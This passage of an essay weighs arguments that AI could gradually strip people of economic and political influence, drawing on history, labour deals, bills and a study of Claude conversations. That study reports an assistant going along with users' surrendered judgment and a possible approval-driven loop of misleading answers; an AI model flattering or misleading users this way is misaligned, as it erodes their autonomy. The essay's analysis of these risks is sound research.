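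The more alarming result is less well supported. Human rulers and owners can eat only so much and live in only so many houses, so even mild goodwill might lead them to leave others enough. Their demand for resources has no obvious limit only when they compete, as in an arms race where all spare electricity goes to weapons. Rulers also have relatives and friends outside the government, and they grew up among the people they govern. None of this guarantees kindness, as Equatorial Guinea shows, but it means people would need less care from those in power than near-perfect alignment would provide.

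Another part of the model does not assume that the software wants anything. Suppose honest companies contribute 20 per cent of their resources to the public, through taxes and other obligations, and some companies find ways to contribute nothing. Inspectors catch half of these cheats and take 30 per cent of their resources. The expected penalty is 15 per cent, which is less than the 20 per cent that cheats save, so they grow faster than honest companies. If inspectors caught 80 per cent of them, the expected penalty would be 24 per cent and cheating would die out. But suppose the same companies supply the inspection systems, and the cheats' systems catch nobody. Detection then falls as cheating spreads, and once more than a sixth of the industry cheats, cheats again grow faster than honest companies.

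Mohseni assumes that institutions will stop needing people, without trying to show it. The model also doesn't show that a stronger side that doesn't need people must harm them, since it could leave them alone. People would be worse off only if they lost something they already had, such as land or electricity, to a side that could outbid or overpower them. Mohseni mentions American horses and mules, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The comparison helps show what happens when need ends, but unlike people, horses never owned property, went to court or voted.

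### Law, habit and belief

A law binds a ruler when enough people would act against the ruler for breaking it. Myerson (2025) notes that a constitution can fail if a leader who violates it still gets enough support to stay in power. At present that support has to include thousands of officers, officials and judges. If software did most of their work, a leader might need only the few people who control the software.

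Legislators could make a leader depend on more people, perhaps a few hundred, by requiring the courts, parliament and regional governments to approve any change to the systems that run the police and the tax office, and by giving each of them its own means of blocking an order. Software without goals would have no loyalty to the president, and it could block an illegal eviction more reliably than a nervous bailiff could. These checks would be a real substitute for public leverage against a single ambitious ruler, but a much weaker one against a governing class whose members agree with one another, because the public would have no hold over any of them. Mohseni's model also suggests that people should settle such terms while they still have leverage, since terms agreed later will reflect the other side's strength.

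Britain kept votes for men after it stopped conscripting them, partly out of habit. Taking the vote away would have caused outrage and gained the government very little. Such habits probably last when ending them brings little advantage, but they are less reliable when large sums or military survival depend on breaking them.

Belief has sometimes overcome large interests. Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire and to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending. Most of the people who had petitioned for abolition had nothing to gain from it. Leverage also played a part, because tens of thousands of enslaved people had rebelled in Jamaica less than two years earlier. AI could also help citizens act on their beliefs. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that they could use it to check politicians'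 claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. This would help voters judge their leaders better, but the leaders could ignore them just as easily as before.

Belief might well be enough to keep people comfortable. Rich countries now give a third of one per cent of what they produce to foreigners. If AI made their economies a hundred times larger, the same share would equal a third of everything they produce today. Belief is much less likely to keep people in control, because a rich ruler can easily afford to share money, but sharing power means accepting decisions the ruler dislikes.

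Law, habit and belief also have to hold under every government. If a government had a 2 per cent chance each year of breaking its promises to the public, those promises would have about an even chance of lasting 35 years. People with leverage can often undo the damage afterwards, as workers and taxpayers have repeatedly done by forcing governments to restore what they took away. People without leverage would have to wait for a later government to restore it voluntarily.

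## Whether the state and culture could still correct the economy

In 1847 Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in Britain's textile mills to ten hours. Mill workers had campaigned for this since the early 1830s, but most couldn't vote, and they needed help from outside the mills. Clergymen spoke at their meetings. Many landowning MPs voted for the limit, partly because they resented the mill owners, who had helped end tariffs on imported grain the year before. Landowners lived mainly on rents and clergymen on the income of the Church, so neither group lost much when the mills ran for fewer hours.

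AI could make such outsiders rare. The power loom changed the mills but left landowners, clergy and newspapers much as they were. AI without goals could take over work in firms, ministries, courts and newsrooms within the same few years. The people who might have restrained the firms would then be losing their own positions or relying on those firms' software. This argument from AI's breadth is separate from the argument that machines will take the new jobs.

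Suppose the economy starts to harm people, and the legislature, the courts and public opinion each have an 80 per cent chance of correcting it. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 per cent (0.2³). If they only ever fail together, from a shared cause, that chance rises to 20 per cent.

However, an institution can use an industry's technology and still check that industry. Electricity also reached every American institution. In the 1920s the power companies paid for friendly newspaper coverage and school materials. In 1935 they flooded Congress with telegrams, many of them forged, against a bill to break up the largest holding companies, but Congress passed it anyway. Electricity had not replaced the legislators' staff, the investigators who exposed the companies, or the voters in their jobs, whereas the argument about AI depends on AI replacing people in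 such roles.

### Loops between wealth, policy and opinion

Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one part of society to cause losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. More favorable laws and public attitudes then let them replace more people and profit further. A fix in one part of society can also move the problem to another. For example, state payments can replace lost wages but leave households dependent on the next election.

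Some arithmetic helps to show how much such loops can do. Suppose a shock costs people one unit of influence, and each round of consequences costs them a fraction g of what the previous round did. The total loss is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g),

as long as g is below 1. With g = 0.5 the loss doubles to 2 units, and with g = 0.9 it grows to 10. If g is 1 or more, the losses continue until there is no influence left to lose. Mutual reinforcement can therefore make a bad shock worse without leading to collapse, and nobody has measured g for an economy, a state and a culture.

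The same formula applies to gains. Davidson asked why the three systems shouldn't improve one another, since they start out working fairly well. Well-paid citizens can afford newspapers and lawyers, which help keep governments honest, and honest governments protect citizens' pay. Something like this happened in western Europe after 1945.

A loop amplifies whatever pushes on it, so a good starting position doesn't guarantee that the state and culture could still correct the economy. On the discontinuity view, the push comes from the money employers save by replacing people, and it continues for as long as AI gets cheaper. David Krueger replied to Davidson that the most worrying case is one in which the public is persuaded to hand power to AI as fast as possible. Davidson agreed that attitudes could shift this way even while people kept their money, but thought that ordinary competition would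 cause the shift and that the interaction between the economy, the state and culture would add little. He seems right about where the push comes from, but the interaction matters more for whether anyone can stop it.

### What has limited culture

According to Kulveit and colleagues, culture has also been limited because beliefs and customs have needed living people to pass them on. To last, a culture has needed ideas that kept people alive and reasonably productive. For example, the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have a handful.

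The limit removes customs that ruin their followers quickly, but it does little about those that harm their followers slowly or harm other people. Smoking, for example, killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century and still spread, because it usually kills smokers long after they have raised children and offered cigarettes to their friends.

AI could loosen this limit on harmful culture further without having goals. If a company earns advertising money from a conspiracy theory, its software can keep producing new versions whether or not the believers prosper. And if an economy needed few workers, a pastime that left millions of people unfit for work would cost employers and the treasury much less than it does now. Part of the limit would remain as long as advertisers needed living customers.

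### Resistance, and other things the scenarios leave out

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse. People who resist would lower g. If each lost unit of influence caused a further loss of 0.9 but also provoked resistance that won back 0.4, the total loss would be 2 units instead of 10. Jedlička names several things that could provide corrective feedback or cause societies to develop differently from one another.

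People act on their interpretation of events. If depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička suggests that whom the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused it. Resistance could therefore begin well before AI can replace most people, and a widely believed forecast of disempowerment might help to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in which the expectation of much more powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. Expectations can also speed up disempowerment, as when the person close to DOGE defended firing experts on the grounds that AI would soon replace them.

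People also organise. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the AI industry, opposed by a movement of people displaced by AI. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

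Early decisions can fix a technology's course for a long time. In 1846 Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by choosing a standard width of track, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped the same width replace more than twenty others in the United States. Jedlička expects present choices about AI, such as whether companies publish their models, to have similarly lasting effects. This is a good reason to doubt that only one future is possible, but less clearly a reason for optimism, because a society can also get stuck with a bad choice.

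Countries also differ. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's ruling party can restrict companies when it chooses. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, rather than cause the global and permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A country that kept people in important roles would also let voters elsewhere compare their lives with those of its citizens. But countries compete, and if keeping people in charge is expensive, that country would have to remain rich and well enough defended to survive as an example.

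Jedlička's last mechanism concerns how people feel about machines. In an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues, children became attached within days to robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Adults who feel that way about a machine may defend it politically, while others may rebel against software that monitors and directs them.

Jedlička does not claim that resistance would win. A government that crushes a revolt may end up stronger, and examples of societies recovering from earlier shocks may only reflect survivorship bias. The critique makes it less plausible that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but it does not settle what happens when people fight back. The record of earlier resistance is more useful for that question.

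### Why some machine-breakers lost

The Luddites were skilled textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North, mainly in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička describes them as protesting against power looms, which was true in Lancashire. In Nottinghamshire they smashed knitting frames, a type of machine two centuries old, in protest at low pay and shoddy goods, and some employers raised their rates. In Yorkshire they attacked frames that did the work of croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, made frame-breaking punishable by death, and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817, and by then most croppers had little or no work.

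The farm labourers who took part in the Swing riots of 1830 were poorer and less organised, but had more success against the machines. They destroyed several hundred threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. The courts hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet for many years farmers did not bring the machines back on the old scale. Labour was so cheap that a threshing machine saved a farmer little, and farmers also paid the local tax that supported labourers without work. Some farmers had taken their own machines apart before the rioters arrived.

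The workers' courage and numbers therefore seem to have mattered less than what employers stood to gain. Croppers' employers saved a great deal by using the new frames and could call on the army, while farmers saved little from threshing machines and had to live among the people whose work the machines did. AI might be as easy to give up as threshing machines if it cut costs by two per cent, but it would not be if it cut them by half.

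Once the law let them organise, later workers won more by striking than by breaking machines. Most of the dockers in the London strike of 1889 were easy to replace, since they worked by the day and there were always more men at the gates than jobs. They still won a minimum of sixpence an hour after about five weeks, largely because the stevedores, who knew how to load a ship safely and were hard to replace, stopped work with them. Supporters in Australia also sent more than £30,000.

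In 1960 the longshoremen's union on the American west coast let employers mechanise the docks in return for a guarantee against layoffs for its registered members and a fund of about $5 million a year, which paid for early retirement among other things. The union could still close every port from Seattle to San Diego, so the employers had good reason to pay. Its members did well out of the bargain, but it did not preserve jobs for their sons. Over the following decades, containers replaced most manual cargo handling and the number of longshoremen fell.

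### When nobody is hard to replace

Kulveit and colleagues answer such hopes by arguing that strikes lose their power once employers can replace labour, and revolts lose theirs once governments can replace soldiers. The dock strike shows that replaceable workers can still win if they have allies who are hard to replace, as the dockers had in the stevedores. AI would therefore have to replace those allies as well. Today, the electricians who build data centres could be such allies. If robots could do their work too, strikers would have no such allies left.

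In 1812, soldiers were reliable enough for the British government to defeat the Luddites without automated weapons. Drones would remove the risk that soldiers refuse orders. Such refusal was never certain, but it decided some of the largest revolts, as in Russia in 1917.

This reply is persuasive about a late stage of automation but much less so about the years before it. A workforce that is half replaceable can still stop production, and it has a strong reason to bargain while it can. The longshoremen did so, and several unions have negotiated over AI.

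### What people are doing about it

Hollywood's actors have won one of the stronger agreements. The contract they ratified in June 2026 says studios will "overwhelmingly" use union actors, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that is not a replica of a real actor, must show that it would add "significant additional value", and the union can negotiate over its use. The two sides didn't define that phrase, so the protection will depend on later disputes. The deal lasts four years instead of the usual three, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, which is a long time to leave the phrase undefined while the technology improves.

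Other unions have won a say in decisions or limits on layoffs. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes an agreement that gives health workers' unions a part in the hospital group's decisions about AI. Management at Eastern Illinois University agreed not to lay off union-represented staff "as a direct result" of using generative AI, according to a guide to bargaining over AI by the teachers' union AFT (2026). A bookshop in Washington, D.C., agreed in a contract covering seven people that AI may enhance its employees' work but not replace it, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*.

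A ban on layoffs does little about jobs that employers never fill. In the American payroll data discussed earlier, most of the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations came from reduced hiring. A university can keep a promise not to lay off any current lecturer and still replace each one with software on retirement, much as the ports did with longshoremen. Employers also resist AI protections. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that two unions sought them in contract talks in October 2026, and that an arbitration ruling showed how hard they would be to get.

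Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need more power to counterbalance their employers as those employers adopt AI, and proposes stronger bargaining rights to provide it. If the discontinuity view is right, those rights will help workers most in the next few years.

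Both the correcting feedback that Jedlička expects and the reinforcing feedback that Kulveit and colleagues fear were visible in the summer of 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, half of American adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and only one in ten was more excited than concerned. A few weeks later, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. In August, however, investors and AI executives launched a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million pledged to support candidates who favoured lighter rules.

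Lawsuits have worked best where AI companies broke an existing rule. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The ruling did not restrict the use of AI to do writers' work, which no law forbids.

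### Whether people would notice

All of these corrections depend on people seeing that something is wrong, and *Memetic Capture* (2026) suggests they might not. Culture largely creates people's preferences, as Kulveit told Davidson, so a slow change in those preferences would feel like wanting something new, not like a loss. Boycotts and elections would then fail because nobody would see anything to correct.

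This is a serious problem for slow changes in taste, and less of one for changes that cost people their income. It could also imply that people can never reject what their culture taught them, since every culture shapes the people who judge it. Yet some people brought up to accept slavery campaigned against it. The argument is also hard to test, because we would expect a lack of complaints whether the harm was hidden or there was none.

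The most direct evidence on the question comes from *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 and later presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Two Anthropic researchers, with Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, both co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their own values.

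To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. A smaller model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and a larger one graded the rest on each of the three risks as none, mild, moderate or severe. If a user asked about a worrying symptom, the grade would be "none" if Claude sensibly advised seeing a doctor and "severe" if it confirmed the user's self-diagnosis without caveats.

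| Risk to the user | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments not their own | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against their values | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates, from Anthropic's summary of the research, are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

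Claude rarely steered users. They asked it what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to a partner, and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgment and Claude going along with it. This finding fits the idea of disempowerment by AI without goals, because a program that only supplies what people request could produce the same pattern.

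The grades measure a risk of harm more than harm itself. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them appeared in about 1 conversation in 2,000, and signs that they had done something against their values in about 1 in 5,500. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude. The grading is also rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as severe. The data cover one company's product, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. They also didn't compare AI with advice from friends, horoscopes or newspapers, so the rates can't show whether AI misleads people more than those sources do.

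The researchers also studied more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over that year. The researchers could not identify the cause, but it may be a change in who gives ratings or in how much people confide in Claude.

Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to others. If companies trained their models to win approval, this could create a reinforcing loop in which each new model gives people more of what misleads them. The researchers tested one link in that loop on 360 artificial prompts. They had Claude write 32 answers to each prompt and selected those that scored best on the kind of model companies use to predict which answers people will prefer. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the loop is possible but did not show up in this test.

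The ratings also give some idea of when people notice. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. It stayed above average when they had come to believe something false and acted on it. If voters judged AI in government the same way, they would treat it roughly as they have always treated politicians, punishing decisions they came to regret and rewarding comforting falsehoods.

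## Whether the change would outrun the institutions that have to adapt

People who notice that they are losing influence still need time to do something about it. Colleges have to design courses, legislators have to pass laws, and founders have to build companies that hire. One argument for the discontinuity view grants that such responses worked in the past, but holds that AI could outrun them. It describes a race between two rates:

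1. AI takes over people's roles at a certain rate.
2. Schools, welfare systems, legislatures and new firms find people other roles, or protect those without one, at another rate.
3. Earlier technologies spread over decades, so the response was late but eventually caught up.
4. AI spreads much faster, while the response takes about as long as it always did.
5. Far more people are therefore without a role at any one time, and they may lose their influence for good before the response arrives.

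Under Little's law, a rule from the study of queues, the number of people waiting equals the number who join the queue each year multiplied by the average wait in years. If 2 in every 100 workers lose their roles each year and need five years to find comparable ones, 10 in 100 are waiting at any time. If 8 in 100 lose their roles each year, with the same five-year wait, 40 are waiting. Cutting the wait to fifteen months would bring the number back to 10, so fast change does little harm if the response is equally fast.

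In the stress test described earlier, Chen assumes that the response falls behind technical improvement because training, regulation and the redesign of organisations take longer. Chen also assumes that when lost wages reduce firms' sales, the firms automate more to protect their profits.

### Spinners and weavers

This race happened twice in the British cotton industry, with opposite results. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Machines had cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780 and to 300 by about 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Workers rioted against the spinning machines in 1779 but made no further attempts to stop them. Cheap yarn had created a huge demand for hand weavers, and many former spinners took up weaving at home because it was easy to learn and needed little equipment.

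Weavers displaced by machines had no comparable trade to move into. Edmund Cartwright proposed a mechanical loom in 1784, and William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful one in 1803. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2016) estimates that Horrocks's loom averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. Mill owners could still profit from it by running it 12 to 14 hours a day and hiring women at lower wages. Later looms averaged 76 passes a minute by 1822, about 100 by 1836 and 200 by 1860.

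Nearly a quarter of a million people wove by hand at the trade's peak, between 1810 and 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson say weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, while Allen dates the collapse to the 1820s. The power loom arrived and improved slowly, and it saved labour less quickly than the spinning machines had. Weavers nevertheless suffered more than spinners had, because new kinds of work were not widespread until after about 1850.

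Wages across the whole economy also lagged. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent, according to Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009). Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and wages by 123 per cent. In Allen's explanation, the new machines made capital more profitable, owners reinvested the profits, and eventually there was enough capital for wages to keep up with output. This explanation doesn't rely on any change in politics.

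Other historians dispute parts of this account. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than it claims, which would make workers the winners. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that labour's share of income changed little. In his figures, wages roughly kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers made, but lagged when measured against the prices of what they bought, so living standards still grew more slowly than output.

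A sixty-year pause in average wage growth is longer than most working lives. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, identifies another period of flat average wages in Britain and the United States after 1970, so democracy and public schooling may not have shortened such pauses much.

### Factory inspectors and electric motors

Parliament passed its first factory act in 1802, but most contemporaries agreed that it was poorly enforced. Magistrates were supposed to appoint visitors to check the mills, but the visitors rarely reported and appointments tailed off, as Innes recounts in *Origins of the Factory Acts*. The Act of 1833 created the first salaried inspectors, but there were four for 4,000 mills, and owners widely evaded the law, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*. An inspector responsible for a quarter of the mills would have needed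 more than a year and a half to see each one once, even if he visited two every working day.

Parliament then required owners to fence off dangerous machinery in 1844, and in 1867 it extended the rules to all factories with 50 or more workers, as UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* describes. The 1867 extension came 64 years after Horrocks's patent. These laws did nothing for hand weavers working at home, whom Parliament had refused a minimum wage in 1808.

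The delay was partly due to workers' lack of political power. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively for much of the period. Legislators who answer to nearly every adult have more reason to act quickly, so a modern democracy would probably adapt faster than Victorian Britain did with its factory laws.

Electricity itself was slow to spread. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1900, just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Owners delayed the switch because their factories, built around steam or water power, still worked, and scrapping them would have lost money, according to a 1990 paper by Paul David quoted in *The dynamo, the computer,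 and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023).

The last stage was fast. The efficiency with which American manufacturers used labour and capital grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1 per cent a year for about thirty years. Yet workers did well in that decade. Rapid change is much easier to live through when employers are competing for workers, as they were then. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, employers were short of labour, and hourly industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier.

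People may have less than forty years to adapt to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, but a company that replaces clerks with software doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out, and it can often rent the software by the month.

### How fast AI is spreading

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with earlier technologies by counting the years since each one's first usable product.

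| Technology | Starting point | Use at work |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1896 | A tenth of factory power after 8 years |
| Personal computers | 1977 | 25% of workers after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 26% of workers after 5 years, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 33% of workers after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

On this measure AI is spreading faster than the personal computer and about as fast as the internet, but the result depends on the starting point. Esposito and Zhang start with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that hardly any office worker could have used. AI reached 45 per cent of workers about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Computers took twelve years to reach the same level after the IBM PC, which Esposito and Zhang treat as the equivalent milestone.

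OpenAI said in its September 2026 *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported in October that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in businesses outside farming was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year before, close to the average annual rise since 1947.

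Productivity growth gives a rough limit on how fast machines are replacing work. If AI took over 5 per cent of all working hours in a year, and the economy produced the same amount with the remaining hours, output per hour would rise by 5.3 per cent. Across the economy, it is rising far more slowly than that. The code figure is compatible with this, because software developers are only about one in a hundred American workers. Even if all of them doubled their output, national output per hour would get a one-time rise of only a per cent or two.

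But the limit is loose. A programmer who loses a job and finds work as a waiter lowers average productivity, which hides some of the gain from automation. Productivity figures also don't measure who makes decisions. A manager who spends all day accepting a program's recommendations still works eight hours and may produce no more than before. People could therefore lose influence faster than they lose working hours. But only 24 per cent of American businesses with employees were using AI by October 2026, so people in most of them can't yet have lost much influence this way.

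### The same gain, sudden or gradual

Esposito and Zhang, both affiliated with the AI company micro1, also estimate how much speed matters. In their model, a firm automates a task when AI plus human checking costs less than a person. Lower costs eventually let the firm sell more and hire again, but finding new customers takes time. Entrepreneurs also use AI to start businesses, which take time to develop before they hire.

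They then make AI 50 per cent more efficient and reduce the effort of starting a project by a quarter. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, the hours that employees work fall immediately by 4.6 per cent and take about three years to recover. Real wages initially fall by 9 per cent. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23 per cent and recover before the seventh year ends. In a workforce of 160 million, the sudden gain removes the equivalent of about 7.4 million jobs, while the seven-year gain removes fewer than 400,000. If the gain spreads over two years and existing firms are slow to expand, the losses are between 1.1 and 1.9 per cent.

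This is the clearest support for the speed argument, since the technology is identical in each case and only the timing differs. But people in the model always return to work, because human checking never disappears and new businesses need human employees. This leaves open whether new work would go to people at all.

The improvement is also small, since at the current rate chips gain 50 per cent in performance per dollar in about a year and a half. A series of such gains would look more like the two-year case than the seven-year one, except that each new gain would come before workers had recovered from the last.

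Esposito and Zhang's comparison of 84 American industries from 1978 to 1998 provides a rough check on the model's timing. They used patents to measure how exposed each industry was to automation. By 1982, employment at existing firms in more exposed industries had fallen behind that in less exposed ones by about 5 per cent of the industry's 1978 employment, and new firms had made up less than one percentage point of the gap. By 1998 the gap had grown to about 9 points, and new firms had made up nearly 6 of them. The early losses are fairly certain, but the estimates for 1998 are too imprecise to show how much new firms made up. If the pattern is right, new firms needed well over a decade to replace a large part of the jobs lost to automation.

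No such pattern is visible with AI yet. Between the end of 2022 and early 2026, American workplaces that had existed before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6 per cent of 2019 employment. That was no faster than in the preceding three years, and new workplaces added more jobs than these lost. Industries more exposed to AI did not clearly do worse (they lost about 1.1 percentage points more, with a standard error of 1.9). These figures are evidence against a sudden shock of the size in the model, but not against a gradual one.

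### Three bills and no law

Congress has started to respond but has not passed a law on the most advanced AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That same week, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

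Three major proposals were pending in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. But most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029. At the current growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the world's AI computing capacity would roughly quadruple in those 18 months alone.

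The executive branch is moving faster. A White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would formalise what the administration already does. Counting only laws therefore understates how quickly a government can act, although a later president can drop an executive policy more easily than a law.

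The proposals mostly concern dangerous models, but an aligned program that replaces a tax office's staff could pass every safety test. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing gradual disempowerment, because it would let officials limit how quickly AI capabilities grow and require companies to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Limiting that growth would directly slow the loss of human roles and give schools, firms and legislatures more time to adapt.

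### Whether speed can make the loss permanent

A faster loss of roles lengthens the queue described earlier, but the queue shrinks again once the loss stops. If the average wait is five years, a queue of 40 people falls to 20 after about three and a half years and to 5 after about ten. Speed alone therefore causes a painful transition but no permanent loss. For example, British wages recovered even though hand weaving never did as a trade.

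AI might keep taking over new roles for much longer than the power loom did. The loom did one job, and the displacement ended when there were few hand weavers left to replace. As long as AI keeps improving, 40 in every 100 people could be without a role at any given time, even though each of them eventually finds one. People could still end this by slowing the technology or speeding up the response.

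The result is different if the response depends on how many people still have roles. Workers with jobs can strike, pay for retraining and support a union. Suppose that a person without a role has a 20 per cent chance of finding one each year when hardly anyone else is waiting, and that this chance falls in proportion as the number waiting, B, rises towards 100. The number of people who find roles each year is then

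0.2 × B × (1 − B/100),

which is never more than 5. If 4 people in 100 lose their roles each year, the number waiting settles at about 28. If 8 do, it never settles, and after about 24 years nobody has a role. With a constant 20 per cent chance, the same loss of 8 a year would have left 60 people in 100 with roles.

Speed affects whether the loss is permanent in this version, because society can cope with slower loss but not with faster loss. But the permanence comes from assuming that people without roles can't get help. That assumption is the discontinuity view's claim about dependence on participation, and the speed argument can't establish it. If voters without jobs can still make governments act, the queue stops growing.

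### Slow enough to miss and too fast to answer

Gradual disempowerment seems to require change that is too fast for people to respond to in time but slow enough not to alarm them, and faster change is harder to miss. Suppose people become alarmed when 10 in 100 have lost their roles, can no longer force a response once 60 have, and need ten years to respond. Their response would then come too late only if more than 5 in 100 lost their roles each year. At that pace, people would become alarmed within two years.

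Governments can also respond in far less than ten years when a loss of work is obvious. On 20 March 2020, the British government promised to pay most of the wages of workers left idle by the pandemic, and employers could claim the money a month later. So there seem to be few speeds, if any, at which sudden mass unemployment would both escape notice and outpace a government's response.

The gap between the change and the institutions' response is wider for losses that are harder to see. Chen points out that employers can cut labour by laying people off, paying them less or not filling new positions. Chen expects the hiring freeze to come first and to be the hardest to detect, because nobody counts the jobs that firms never create. Official figures can also overstate losses. Esposito and Zhang calculate that if new work took one to three years to appear in the statistics, a real fall in hours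 of 0.23 per cent would look like a fall of 0.6 to 1 per cent. People might therefore worry too early about job losses while overlooking a gradual loss of influence among workers who keep their jobs.

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and dozens of other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding AI safety standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). Their letter cited a summer of incidents involving AI agents, as well as accounts from whistleblowers, which suggests that such events cause alarm. Software without goals that did its job well would produce few such incidents, so gradual disempowerment by it might attract less attention than a more dramatic danger, at least until it affected people's pay.

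However, the argument can hold even if people notice the change. The ten wholesalers could all see it and still dropped their checks. A government may be able to impose a remedy on everyone, but the remedy still has to fit the loss. The British wage scheme worked well because the jobs were expected to return. If the jobs had gone for good, the same payments would have protected people's income without restoring any of their influence.

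### Whether AI also speeds up the response

AI can help institutions adapt as well as disrupt them. The best evidence concerns new firms. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20 per cent more new firms in industries where AI could do more of the work of starting one. One also found that employment and wages grew in those industries. The new firms tend to be smaller, so a given increase in their number may create fewer jobs than it once did.

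Schools and welfare offices could speed up too. A college could use AI to write a course in a week and tutor each student individually, so a laid-off buyer could learn another trade sooner. This would help only if there were still jobs in that trade when the course ended.

AI would speed up legislatures less, because much of their delay comes from disagreement. Suppose a reform takes ten years, with three spent on research, drafting and paperwork and seven on elections, negotiations and court cases. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the reform still takes 7.3 years. Parliament could have drafted the 1833 Act in a few weeks in 1802, but most of its members did not yet want inspectors. AI would also help companies that oppose a reform prepare their objections faster.

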